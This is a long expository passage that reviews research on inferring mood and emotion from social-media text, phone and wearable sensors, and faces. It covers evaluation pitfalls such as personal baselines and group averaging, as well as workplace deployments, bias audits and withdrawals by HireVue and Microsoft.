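These are some of the best results for any comparison with self-reports, but the task was unusually favorable. Each text was an answer to the question "How are you feeling?", and 48 percent of the texts in the training data were lists of feeling words. The writers had already reported their feelings, and GPT-5 converted their words into numbers. This could be very useful to a clinic that collects written diaries, but the results provide little evidence of how well GPT-5 could infer an employee's mood from emails about invoices. The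 scores also combine differences between writers with changes in the same writer, so they do not show how well GPT-5 would detect that one person was getting worse.

Systems in the competition also had to predict how much a writer's ratings would change by the next entry. The winning system did best without the text, using only the writer's recent ratings and a few numbers learned about that writer. It reached correlations of 0.68 for both valence and arousal. A formula that used only the previous rating reached 0.62 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Adding a numerical representation of the text to that formula lowered the correlations to 0.43 and 0.41.

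This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who has just given the lowest possible rating can only stay there or go up, and people in an unusually bad mood tend to return to their normal one. Dinh (2026), in *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, also based short-term predictions on this tendency and combined it with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Such forecasts need a recent self-report to start from, so they cannot replace asking people how they feel.

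Measuring emotion from text rather than self-report can change whether a product appears to work. In the pilot trial *GenAI-DBT* (2026), people learned mindfulness skills from either a general chatbot or a platform based on dialectical behavior therapy, a form of psychotherapy. Sentiment in participants' writing improved more with the therapy-based platform, but their ratings of their own mood did not differ significantly between the two. The emoji ratings were fairly coarse, so they may have missed a real benefit. Alternatively, the platform may have taught people to write more positively without making them feel better. A company that measured only sentiment could not tell which had happened.

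### The mood of counties and countries

For *Temporal Patterns of Happiness and Information in a Global Social Network*, Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011) analyzed 46 billion words that 63 million people had posted on Twitter over 33 months. Their method, which became known as the Hedonometer, uses a lexicon of words rated for how happy they seem and averages those ratings over all the posts from a day or a place. The raters judged words in isolation, and nobody asked the Twitter users how they felt.

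Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, compared this kind of score with surveys, using more than a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties and 1.73 million survey responses collected by Gallup. Counties whose tweets scored as happier tended to have less satisfied residents. Scores from the Hedonometer's word list correlated at −0.27 with life satisfaction, and LIWC's positive words at −0.21.

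Much of the error came from three common words, "lol", "love" and "good", which made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted. People used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being, many of them in the South. When the researchers removed these words, LIWC's correlation with happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13. They chose the words after seeing which ones caused errors, so the same correction might work less well on new data.

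Machine-learning models trained directly on the county surveys did better, reaching correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. But an index of income and education alone correlated at 0.59 with life satisfaction, and most of the links between language and well-being shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for income and education. The models may partly have learned how people write in prosperous places. When the researchers applied the same kinds of methods to 2,321 individual Facebook users, correlations with the users' own answers were below 0.25.

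Text readings matched self-reports much more closely when researchers followed one community from day to day. In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) used a mood survey on the website of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which readers answered 268,128 times over 20 days in November 2020. The researchers compared the daily share of positive answers with the sentiment of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's forum, measured with LIWC and a neural network. The correlation was 0.93, and day-to-day changes in sentiment explained 70 percent of the variation in the changes in reported mood.

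The researchers then registered a prediction and tested it on tweets by Austrian users. The correlation with the survey was 0.63. It rose to 0.90 when they assumed that Twitter lagged a day behind the survey, an adjustment they made after seeing the data. Both figures are uncertain because they are based on only 20 days, and the 95 percent interval for the first runs from 0.26 to 0.84. Austria was also in its second wave of COVID-19 at the time, and the method may be less sensitive when there is no national crisis.

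Even here, one of the word lists, LIWC's negative words, had a correlation of only 0.03 with mood in the newspaper's forum. Pellert and colleagues suspect this is because Austrians often complain and swear in dialect, which the list does not cover.

### What averaging removes, and what it leaves

Suppose each person's text score equals their feeling, plus a bias that everyone in the group shares, plus an individual error. Then, for the group,

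average score = average feeling + shared bias + average individual error.

If the individual errors are independent, they mostly cancel when averaged, because some readings are too high and others too low. The average error has a typical size of s/√n, where s is the typical error for one person and n is the number of people. Averaging over more people does not reduce the shared bias.

Suppose the residents of two towns all feel equally good, at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the software is typically wrong by 3 points for any one person. It is almost worthless for individuals, but averaging over 10,000 people in each town reduces the typical random error to 3/√10,000, or 0.03 points. If people in one town end their messages with "lol", and this adds 0.5 to each of their scores, the software will put that town at about 6.5 and the other at 6.0. Adding a million more people would make this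 false difference look even more certain.

The same software could still detect a change within the town where people often write "lol". If the residents' true average falls from 6.0 to 5.7 overnight, the score falls from 6.5 to 6.2, and the drop of 0.3 is correct because the bias affects both days equally. This may be an important reason the Austrian study succeeded where word lists failed across US counties. Austrian forum users presumably had much the same writing habits on Tuesday as on Monday, whereas people in Mississippi may write differently from people in Vermont all year.

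A correlation of 0.93 doesn't show that the software is fairly good at reading each person. On a forum where everyone discusses the news, for example, a bad day would make posts gloomier and people feel slightly worse on average, even if nobody's post reflected their own life. The software could then track the average mood but misread individuals, such as someone whose daughter was born that morning but who still wrote grimly about the news.

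Suppose the forum's average mood typically varies by 0.3 points from day to day, individuals' feelings vary by 2 points around that average, and the scores of individual posts vary by 3 points around it for unrelated reasons. If we average n people's scores and n people's feelings each day, the correlation between the two averages is

r = 0.09 / √[(0.09 + 4/n)(0.09 + 9/n)].

| People averaged each day | Correlation between text scores and feelings |
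|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

In this example, the software gets no information about how any person differs from the rest, yet it tracks the forum's mood almost perfectly. Real posts usually contain some of that information, so the correlation for individuals would be higher than 0.01, but the population result can't be used to work out how much higher. Researchers have to test individuals separately, and when Jaidka and colleagues did so, they found only weak links.

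A health ministry could therefore reasonably use social media to see whether the national mood fell after a lockdown began, if it periodically checked the readings against a survey. A manager who wants a daily mood score for a team of eight would get mostly noise, plus bias from the team's habits of joking and complaining. Averaging cannot help a school that wants to know which of its students is unhappy, because the school needs a separate reading for each student.

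## Mood prediction from phones and wearables in daily life

A school or clinic that wants a separate reading for each person could use phones and smartwatches, which collect a lot of data even on people who never write or say how they feel. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to predict mood from this data. A mood is usually milder than an emotion and lasts for hours or days instead of seconds or minutes.

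In a typical study, an app runs in the background of a participant's phone for several weeks and records when they move, make calls, send texts and unlock the screen. A wristband may also record sleep and heart rate. Several times a day, the participant answers a prompt on the phone about how they feel, a method called *experience sampling*. A program turns the records from before each answer into *features*, such as minutes of screen use in the preceding half hour. The researchers then train a model to predict the answers from the features and test it on answers they left out of the training.

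These models learn from self-reports, whereas most face and voice systems learn from labels assigned by observers. A correct prediction therefore at least matches what the person said they felt. But the sensors record behavior that may have little to do with feeling. For example, a student whose phone lies still until noon may be depressed, ill or enjoying a day off.

### MoodScope and an attempt to repeat it

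*MoodScope* (LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues, 2013) reported very high accuracy. For two months, 32 iPhone users in China and the United States rated their pleasure and activeness (roughly, valence and arousal) on five-point scales, ideally four times a day. The researchers tried to predict each day's average rating from calls, texts, emails, apps, web browsing and location, and counted a prediction as correct if it came within half a point.

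In LiKamWa and colleagues' study, a model trained only on other people predicted a person's pleasure correctly on 66 percent of days. Always guessing the person's own average did better, at 73 percent. Models trained on two months of each person's own data averaged 93 percent, much better than this guess, so they seemed to be detecting real changes in mood.

In *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (2016), Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues tried a similar method on 27 Dutch students for six weeks. The table shows the share of days on which each method's prediction came within half a point of the student's average rating. The researchers built personalized models in two ways, with similar results, and the table includes only one.

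| Method | Overall mood (1 to 10) | Valence (5-point scale) | Arousal (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized phone model | 57% | 76% | 54% |
| Student's own average | 62% | 85% | 63% |
| Formula using the last two days' mood | 64% | 83% | 63% |

The phone data made the predictions worse than simply assuming that students felt the way they usually did.

The two studies differed in several ways that might explain this. The Dutch app did not collect emails, browsing history or location, and it ran for fewer days. The researchers also excluded four applicants with severe depressive symptoms, whose moods might have varied more. But Asselbergs and colleagues doubt that the missing data would have changed the main result. They suspect the problem was the modeling method, which adds features one at a time and tends to *overfit*, meaning it learns coincidences in the training data.

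Chance correlations are easy to find in such small samples. MoodScope had 128 candidate features and about 60 days of data per person. Even if none of the features were related to mood, about six would correlate with it at the usual 5 percent significance level. LiKamWa and colleagues tested each model on a day they had left out when fitting it, but this prevents the problem only if they also left that day out when choosing the features. Otherwise, some of the 93 percent accuracy was due to chance.

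### What a personal average already achieves

If a student reports feeling "good" on 60 percent of days, a model with 65 percent accuracy is only five percentage points more accurate than always guessing "good".

Combining data from several people can make a model look accurate even if it can't detect changes in anyone's mood. If one person always rates their mood 4 and another always rates it 2, a model whose only input is the phone owner's identity can predict every rating, giving a correlation of 1. But it would still predict 4 if the first person had a terrible day.

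Most people's moods do vary, but often less than people differ from one another. Always guessing each person's own average explains this share of the variation in ratings:

R² = V(between) / [V(between) + V(within)],

where V(between) is the variance of people's averages and V(within) is the variance of each person's ratings around their own average. If the averages have a standard deviation of 1 point and a person's daily ratings have one of 0.5, then R² = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The guesses then correlate at 0.89 with the ratings, without any sensor data.

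Such numbers are realistic. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, report that personal averages can explain over 80 percent of the variance in some mood measures. They call this guess the *personal baseline*, and contrast it with the *population baseline*, which makes the same guess for everyone. They propose judging models by their *user lift*:

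user lift = error of the personal baseline − error of the model.

A model with a user lift of zero is no more accurate than a guess based on the person's usual mood. DeMasi and colleagues calculated user lift for models that used phone location to predict whether people were stressed or happy on a given day. Their data came from one study of 15 students and another of 31 people who were university members or their relatives. For these yes-or-no predictions, the personal baseline always guesses the person's most common answer.

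| Prediction | Baseline error | Model error | User lift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: stressed or not | 29.2% | 29.1% | 0.1 |
| University members and families: happy or not | 16.5% | 18.7% | −2.2 |
| University members and families: stressed or not | 25.2% | 23.4% | 1.8 |

None of these lifts was significantly greater than zero, although the models easily beat the population baseline. Because the study had so few participants, the researchers could have missed a small real improvement in predicting stress. But a company that compared its model only with the population baseline could have advertised any of the three as a success.

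Many researchers made that comparison or none at all. DeMasi and colleagues reviewed studies that predicted stress or mood from sensors and found that about 77 percent did not report a personal baseline. Readers cannot tell whether the high accuracies in those studies improve on that baseline.

Most of this research involved small groups from the general population. Clinics would most want to monitor people with mood disorders, whose moods may swing more. Larger swings would make a person's average mood a less accurate prediction and give a phone more variation to detect.

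### New people, new countries and new years

A commercial mood app needs to work for customers who were not in the study used to develop it. In *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) tested whether models work for new people, using data from 678 students in eight countries who reported their mood 329,974 times in autumn 2020. The models had to separate negative moods from neutral and positive ones.

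The researchers evaluated the models with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score for negative mood to a randomly chosen negative report than to a randomly chosen other report. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Data used for training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other students in the same country | 0.51 on average |
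| The same, plus half of the tested student's own reports | 0.85 on average |
| Students in one other country | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| The same, plus half of the tested student's own reports | 0.66 to 0.73 |

For a new user, the models were close to useless. The scores with personal data look much better, but Meegahapola and colleagues compared them only with chance, and a model can beat chance just by learning who is often unhappy. For example, half of the students might be in a negative mood in 2 percent of their reports and the other half in 18 percent. A model that gives every report from the unhappier half the same high score, and every other report the same low score, would then have an AUROC of 0.72 without detecting any change in anyone's mood.

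The way the researchers divided the reports into training and test sets may also have helped the models. They split each student's reports by mood rather than by date, whereas a real app has to predict tomorrow's mood from past reports. Students gave an average of nearly 490 reports each in about four weeks, so a test report could come an hour or two after a training report from the same afternoon, when the student's mood and the nearby Wi-Fi networks were much the same.

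Still, models with the same amount of personal data did worse when the rest of their data came from abroad, possibly because behavior relates to mood differently in different places. In the UK, for example, students were alone in 87 percent of their negative reports and 68 percent of their positive ones, while in Denmark and China they were more often alone when their mood was positive. A model that had learned from UK students to associate being alone with low mood would make systematic mistakes in Denmark. Models trained in one European country transferred somewhat better to other European countries. However, only 24 of the students were in Denmark and 20 in Mexico, and the pandemic was keeping many students in the study at home.

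Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, tested whether models trained on data from one year work in another. They collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 US students for ten weeks in each of four years. The models were meant to predict whether students reported at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, mostly in weekly surveys, so the results do not directly show how well phones predict mood from hour to hour.

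Each model's score is its *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: how often it correctly identifies reports with symptoms, and how often it correctly identifies reports without them. Guessing gives 0.5. When models trained on the first 80 percent of each student's data and were tested on the rest, the best scored 0.69. The same model scored 0.50 on a year it had not trained on, and the best score by any model on that test was 0.55. No model scored above 0.57 when predicting symptoms in a different year, even for students who took part in more than one year.

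Part of the problem may be that phone data are much better for identifying people than for telling how they feel. Xu and colleagues trained a simple program to identify which of 705 participant records a day of data came from. (Students who returned in another year had more than one record.) With 50 days of training data per record, it was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 0.14 percent for guessing. A model that can recognize students can also predict that those with symptoms early in the term will still have them at the end, which works within one term but fails with new students. The most consistent links between behavior and symptoms were weak. The strongest of these were with shorter sleep and more screen unlocking at night, with correlations a little above 0.1.

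### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) provide one of the most demanding tests so far. They collected 53,139 reports from 282 students at a Korean university between 2020 and 2022, along with phone and Fitbit data. In one test, models trained on students' earlier ratings had to predict their later ones from the sensor data. The researchers classified each rating as high or low relative to that student's own median in the training period. This makes recognizing the student much less useful for prediction, because cheerful and gloomy students both have high and low ratings by their own standards.

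Zhang and colleagues describe the predictive signal across their tests as modest. They also tested models on new students and on a year left out of training. Methods designed to generalize to new people improved a simple neural network but did not consistently beat older methods based on decision trees. All of these models used features the researchers had calculated in advance, so the benchmark does not show whether large models trained on raw signals from many thousands of wearables would do better.

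Researchers have also started to use large language models for this task. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (2026) uses one to guide predictions of negative affect from phone, smartwatch and ring data. It splits each person's ratings at their own median, which makes its test fairer than most. But its mood data come from only 21 students, too few to tell whether the method would work for people in general.

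Some researchers are more optimistic about detecting feelings while people use social media. *Before You Scroll Again* (Kim, 2026) describes one study that predicted passing feelings from phone sensors with high accuracy, and another that distinguished up to eight emotional states while people scrolled. This task may be easier because the sensor data and the feeling come from the same few minutes, whereas MoodScope estimated mood over a whole day. But accuracy means little without a personal baseline, because a model that always guesses "bored" will usually be right about someone who is usually bored while scrolling.

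Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, recorded people's faces during ordinary phone use to measure their smiles. More intense smiling was associated with more physical activity and more exposure to light, but both associations were small, with coefficients of about 0.04. Activity and light also tend to improve mood but are not measures of it. Because smiles matched most kinds of pleasure poorly in laboratory experiments, smile measurements from phones still need to be checked against people's own reports of how they feel.

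### Can a watch tell anger from fear?

Smartwatches measure heart rate, and some also measure sweating through the skin's electrical conductance. If each emotion had its own bodily pattern, a watch might be able to detect anger without any data on its wearer's habits.

In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Siegel, Sands and colleagues looked for such patterns in a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies. The studies induced emotions in adults and measured responses of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. About 59 percent of the measures increased on average, so emotions did affect the body, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion category from another. Results also varied a good deal within each category, and the method of inducing the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little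 of this variation.

Barrett was one of the two senior researchers on the meta-analysis, and her theory of constructed emotion predicts this result. Someone who shouts in anger needs a different heart rate from someone who sits through a meeting silently angry. Those who think each emotion has its own bodily pattern could argue that emotions in the laboratory may be too weak to produce it fully. A watch would then have to detect the pattern in daily life, where climbing stairs and drinking coffee also affect the wearer's body.

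*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites an earlier review by Kreibig of 134 studies, in which anger typically raised heart rate and made the intervals between beats less variable. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, even though it seems more favorable to wearables, because a response can be fairly reliable without being specific to one emotion. A watch that detects a faster heartbeat may detect many episodes of anger, along with many of fear, excitement and physical exertion.

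Later studies have reported more distinctive patterns, but these are hard to interpret because of how researchers induce emotions. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found that certain bodily states were more common during some emotional film clips than others, but all participants watched the clips in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* points out that researchers often choose films or music that separate the emotion categories as clearly as possible, then train a classifier to find those categories. Such a classifier may fail on everyday anger, because everyday anger and fear can be much more alike than the films chosen to evoke them.

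Siegel and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust a watch that displays "angry". They are not evidence against a watch that estimates how activated its wearer feels, because Siegel and colleagues did not test whether bodily signals reveal valence or arousal.

### How far could phones reduce the need to ask?

All the mood models described here need people to report their moods first, and some need many reports. After ten days, MoodScope's models trained only on the user's own data were correct 40 percent of the time. Adding other people's data raised this to 72 percent. The models trained only on the user's data took about 30 days to pass 75 percent, or roughly 120 ratings at four a day.

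Learning someone's usual mood takes much less effort. If daily ratings vary independently around a steady average with variance V, then guessing the average of n earlier days has an expected squared error of

V(1 + 1/n).

After ten days, the error is only 10 percent larger than it would be with unlimited data. Asking a person once a day for ten days, then stopping for a while, is therefore enough to learn how they generally feel, without sensor data. Phone sensing would be useful only if it could detect departures from that average.

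They could do so by helping to decide when to ask. LiKamWa and colleagues suggested asking only when the model has low confidence. Alternatively, a phone could prompt its owner when their behavior looks unusual. Suppose a person has 10 bad days in every 100, and the phone flags 20 days, including 4 of the bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.61, which is between the best GLOBEM results for a new year and for the same students later in the term. The table compares this with other schedules.

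| When the phone asks | Questions in 100 days | Bad days found |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100 | 10 |
| On 20 random days | 20 | 2 on average |
| On the 20 flagged days | 20 | 4 |

Even a weak detector would find twice as many bad days as asking on random days would. But it would miss six out of ten bad days, which could be unacceptable for someone at risk of suicide. The answers would also make the person seem unhappier than they are, because 20 percent of the flagged days are bad compared with 10 percent of all days. To correct this, the phone should also send questions on some random days.

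Those random questions would have to continue after the model was trained, because only the person's answers would show if it had stopped working. People change jobs, phones and habits, and the GLOBEM models did badly in a different year even on students whose data they had been trained on. LiKamWa and colleagues also warn that travel or a work deadline can change how someone uses a phone without changing their mood.

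Asking too often also causes problems. Asselbergs and colleagues paid students up to €47.50 to keep answering, and they cite evidence that response rates fall considerably after two weeks. But researchers may not need to ask so often. Over the three years of EmoPhone, Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of prompts from 15 a day to 10, and participants still answered about seven on each day they took part. Most of the students were different each year, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that many of the extra prompts produced no additional answers.

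The question can also be short. Meegahapola and colleagues asked only about valence, with five choices from very negative to very positive. One such question a day takes a few seconds to answer and measures changes in mood directly, though with the usual faults of self-report. A phone that replaced the question would have to record its owner's movements, calls and sleep, and would still often miss a bad day. Clinics would do better to ask people who are able and willing to answer, and to use sensors mainly to choose a good time to ask.

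## Systems in use: audits, withdrawals and the people being read

Unlike volunteers in a mood study, employees and job applicants may not know what is being measured, or may be unable to refuse without losing the job. The number of people affected is hard to estimate. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi's *Emotion AI at Work* (2023) cites an industry forecast that half of US employers would use emotion software to monitor mental well-being by 2024.

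### Where organizations use the software

Most accounts of real deployments come from vendors, workers or campaigners. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 US workers in 2021, for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employers used software to infer their emotions, and three of those six worked in customer service. One said that when the software rated her as "not perky enough", it whispered to her during the call that she needed to smile more. Another worker's call center analyzed webcam recordings. A colleague's performance review there combined the results with other data and suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt their ability to do the job.

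The researchers relied on the workers' descriptions and did not examine the software. The interviews therefore show what employers did with the readings, but not whether the colleague was dissatisfied.

*AB 1883* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyzes a bill on workplace surveillance. The labor federation sponsoring the bill told the committee that MetLife and Humana had used emotion recognition software from Verint (described as the former Cogito) to make sure call-center workers sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors reportedly learned which workers had received the most suggestions from the software. The federation is campaigning for the bill, so its account is not independent evidence. If it is right, the ranking could easily mislead supervisors, because workers who handle complaints would probably get more suggestions than those who take new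 orders.

In the one classroom case among the interviews, the software analyzed the teacher rather than the students. Her employer included her tone of voice and facial expressions during remote lessons in her performance metrics. She said managers told teachers they weren't expressing themselves "the right way" and might not be rehired. A health-care aide described similar monitoring of conversations with patients.

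Sources give less detail about other settings. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reports that emotion software is used in places such as train stations to detect potential conflict or crime, but it names no operator and gives no error rates. In advertising, companies can film a test audience to see which parts of a commercial get a reaction. Affectiva's website, which the California committee quotes, promises a "complete and nuanced understanding of human behavior, actions, and thoughts" from facial analysis combined with other sensors. Laboratory studies of faces and feelings do not support a claim that broad, although averages over a large audience can be informative.

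A voice assistant that processes the sound of a request can change its reply to suit the user's tone without displaying an emotion label. A user who gets an unusually soothing answer may never learn that the assistant treated them as upset, and so never get the chance to correct it.

| Setting | Input | Use of the result | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centers | Voice, sometimes webcam video | Prompts during calls, reports to supervisors, performance reviews | None in these accounts |
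| Remote teaching | Teacher's face and voice | Performance metrics and coaching | None in the teacher's account |
| Health care | Aide's conversations with patients | Monitoring of the aide's manner | None in the aide's account |
| Hiring (HireVue, before 2020) | Face, voice and words | Ranking of applicants | Company found that nonverbal data added little |
| Mining | Brain waves | Fatigue alerts | Company's claim only |
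| Train stations | Biometric data, such as faces | Detecting possible conflict or crime | No error rates given |
| Advertising | Faces of a test audience | Comparing commercials | Better for group averages than for individuals |
| Voice assistants | Sound of the user's request | Adjusting the reply | Mixed results in tests of audio models |

### Why HireVue stopped analyzing faces

HireVue sells software for video interviews in which applicants record answers to standard questions. Its system used to analyze their facial movements, words and voices to produce an "employability" score. By 2019, more than 100 employers used it, including Hilton and Unilever, and it had analyzed more than a million people, according to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald. The score was meant to predict success at work rather than identify emotions such as happiness or fear. But the privacy group EPIC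 (2021), which had filed a complaint about HireVue with the US Federal Trade Commission, said the company also claimed to measure "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes".

HireVue removed visual analysis from its new assessments in early 2020 and announced this in January 2021. In its press release, HireVue (2021) said it did so because software had become so much better at analyzing language that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value to assessments".

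*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, a Fortune newsletter by Kahn (2021), reports that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a HireVue model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The figures came from Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said that given people's concerns about bias, "it wasn't worth the incremental value we might have been getting from it".

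According to these figures, applicants' faces and other nonverbal behavior contributed about 0.25% of the predictive power of HireVue's models for most jobs. An applicant's face could still be informative. Someone who talks enthusiastically about helping a customer may also smile, so a model that already has the words would gain little from the smile. The figures also don't measure how well the software could detect feelings, which it was not trying to predict.

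HireVue announced the results of an outside audit at the same time. The auditor, ORCAA, examined one assessment for early-career applicants, and HireVue quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Kahn adds that the auditors recommended investigating whether the system was biased against some accents, and that minority applicants were more likely to give very short answers. The system had difficulty scoring these answers, so it sent a disproportionate number of minority applicants' interviews to human reviewers.

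Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue's software was still using applicants' intonation to help with hiring decisions after the company stopped analyzing their faces.

### Why Microsoft withdrew emotion inference

Microsoft gave more scientific reasons for its withdrawal. In June 2022, the company announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its face service would stop inferring emotional states. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers kept it until June 30, 2023. Microsoft said its work with internal and external researchers had raised questions about privacy and "the lack of consensus on a definition of 'emotions'". It also cited "the inability to generalize the linkage between facial expression and emotional state" across uses, regions and demographic groups.

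This was a change for Microsoft, which had once said that particular facial expressions communicated these emotions universally. The company also worried that customers could use the service to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

The service stopped reporting some visible features, such as smiles and facial hair. Misuse might explain the removal of smile detection, because a customer who receives "smiling" can easily treat it as "happy". The scientific objections do not explain it, since detecting a smile requires no theory of emotion.

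Despite the withdrawal, Microsoft kept the technology for "controlled accessibility scenarios", including its app Seeing AI, which describes blind users' surroundings to them. Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft’s Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* quotes the company as saying that it needed to carefully examine all AI systems that claim to infer emotional states, whether they analyze faces or use other technology.

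### Audits of unequal errors

Four years before Microsoft's decision, Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, found a problem with the company's service. Rhue ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players through Microsoft's software and a competitor, Face++. The portraits suited an audit because the players were all men looking at the camera and were similar in age, clothing and fitness.

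Face++ and Microsoft's software both gave Black players more negative scores on average than White players. In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports that Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as White faces, and Microsoft's software rated them three times as contemptuous.

This could happen even when both players were smiling, as with Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White. Face++ gave them similar smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 39.2 percent happy and 27 percent angry, and Hayward 59.7 percent happy and 0.13 percent angry. Microsoft's software rated both men as more than 90 percent happy, though it gave Collison a small contempt score and Hayward none.

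The two programs were biased in different ways. Face++ rated Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. With Microsoft's software, the difference was largest when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened.

Nobody asked the players how they felt, so Rhue could not determine which scores were correct. Players matched by their smiles may also still have differed in other ways, such as the position of their brows. But athletes posing for official portraits probably did not differ in anger by race as much as their scores did.

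Both products have presumably changed since 2018, and Microsoft has withdrawn its emotion scores. But in 2025 Khan and Stinson found similar racial differences in two research models. A company that assesses faces with a general-purpose model would need to repeat such an audit on that model, with the prompt and kind of pictures it plans to use.

### How a small average bias produces many wrong flags

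A modest difference in average scores can have large effects when a company flags everyone above a threshold. Suppose a program scores the anger in workers' voices, and none of the workers is angry. Their scores still vary from call to call because of noise, tiredness and how each person talks. Let the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, around an average of 20 for group A and 23 for group B. The share of calls above a threshold t is

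share flagged = 1 − Φ((t − m) / s),

where m is the group's average, s is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

| Threshold | Wrong flags per 100,000 calls, group A | Wrong flags per 100,000 calls, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15,866 | 24,196 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2,275 | 4,457 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 135 | 347 | 2.6 |

Although the bias is only three points and the two groups' scores mostly overlap, a small shift moves a large proportion of the few calls that score far above average over the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong flags but divides them more unequally between the groups.

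With frequent monitoring, the difference shows up in each person's record. At a threshold of 40, a group A worker who takes 1,000 calls in a month would get about 23 wrong flags, and a group B worker would get about 45. Nearly all the names at the top of a list of the most-flagged workers would come from group B. A supervisor who receives that list may take it as confirmation that these workers have an attitude problem, although in this example nobody was angry on any call.

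### What people expect from emotion software at work

Most people have never knowingly worked under such a system, so researchers have also asked what they would expect from one. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analyzed written answers from 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample balanced to represent the country by sex, age and ethnicity. The researchers added 106 people of color, transgender or non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness to include enough people from these groups.

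Participants read 28 scenarios in which an employer inferred emotions for a purpose such as detecting mental illness early. They then described, in their own words, any benefits and risks to themselves.

| What participants wrote about | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Inaccurate readings | 36% |
| Unfair decisions, such as being fired or denied a promotion | 33.4% |
| No benefit to them at all | 32% |
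| More support or awareness of health needs | 30.6% |
| Bias against marginalized groups | 15.9% |
| Earlier detection of health problems | 15.9% |
| Changing their own behavior or feelings to conform | 7.6% |
| Less bias than a human manager | 3% |

These are the percentages of people who raised each point without being asked about it directly, so they don't show how many would agree with it. If the researchers had asked everyone, "Would you smile more if software were watching?", far more than 7.6 percent might have said yes. The scenarios also suggested benefits but no harms, which makes it more striking that about a third of participants saw no benefit for themselves, though some may have been reacting against the scenarios.

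The answers also show that better accuracy would resolve only some of the objections. One participant wanted to keep her mental state private unless she chose to share it, so a perfect detector would be worse for her than an inaccurate one.

A 2025 survey described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI* found that people of color were generally more comfortable with emotion AI than White people were. The exceptions included public spaces and job interviews, where a stranger may act on a wrong reading.

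### Performing the expected emotion

Many jobs require workers to show feelings they don't have. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this *emotional labor*. A flight attendant who smiles at a rude passenger is doing it, and so is a nurse who stays calm in an emergency.

Workers interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues said that monitoring made this labor constant. The remote teacher controlled her face and lowered her voice to keep the software from detecting stress or her disagreement with a lesson plan. She was protecting her privacy as well as following her employer's rules. Two Black women, the customer service worker and the health-care aide, described having to stay positive with people who insulted them because of their race. If a Black worker also has to smile more widely before the software stops reporting contempt, as Rhue's results suggest was the case with Microsoft's, that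 worker has to make more effort to get the same score.

Researcher Emine Akar warned in HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work* that such machines may "begin to discipline us" by nudging our expressions. The interviews give this some support, since the aide also used the word "discipline". Some workers said the pressure affected their feelings as well. The teacher felt she wasn't allowed even to experience negative emotions at work, regardless of how she behaved. Others described worry and exhaustion. The study shows how these effects can happen, but it included only six knowingly monitored workers, too few to show how common they are.

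This effort makes the software's readings less informative. A smile is evidence of contentment only if people smile more often when they are content than when they aren't. Suppose a worker is content on 100 calls and unhappy on another 100. Before monitoring, the worker smiles on 60 of the content calls and 20 of the unhappy ones. Under monitoring, the worker smiles on 95 of the content calls and 85 of the unhappy ones.

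| | Before monitoring | After monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a smile | 80 | 180 |
| Share of smiling calls on which the worker is content | 75% | 53% |
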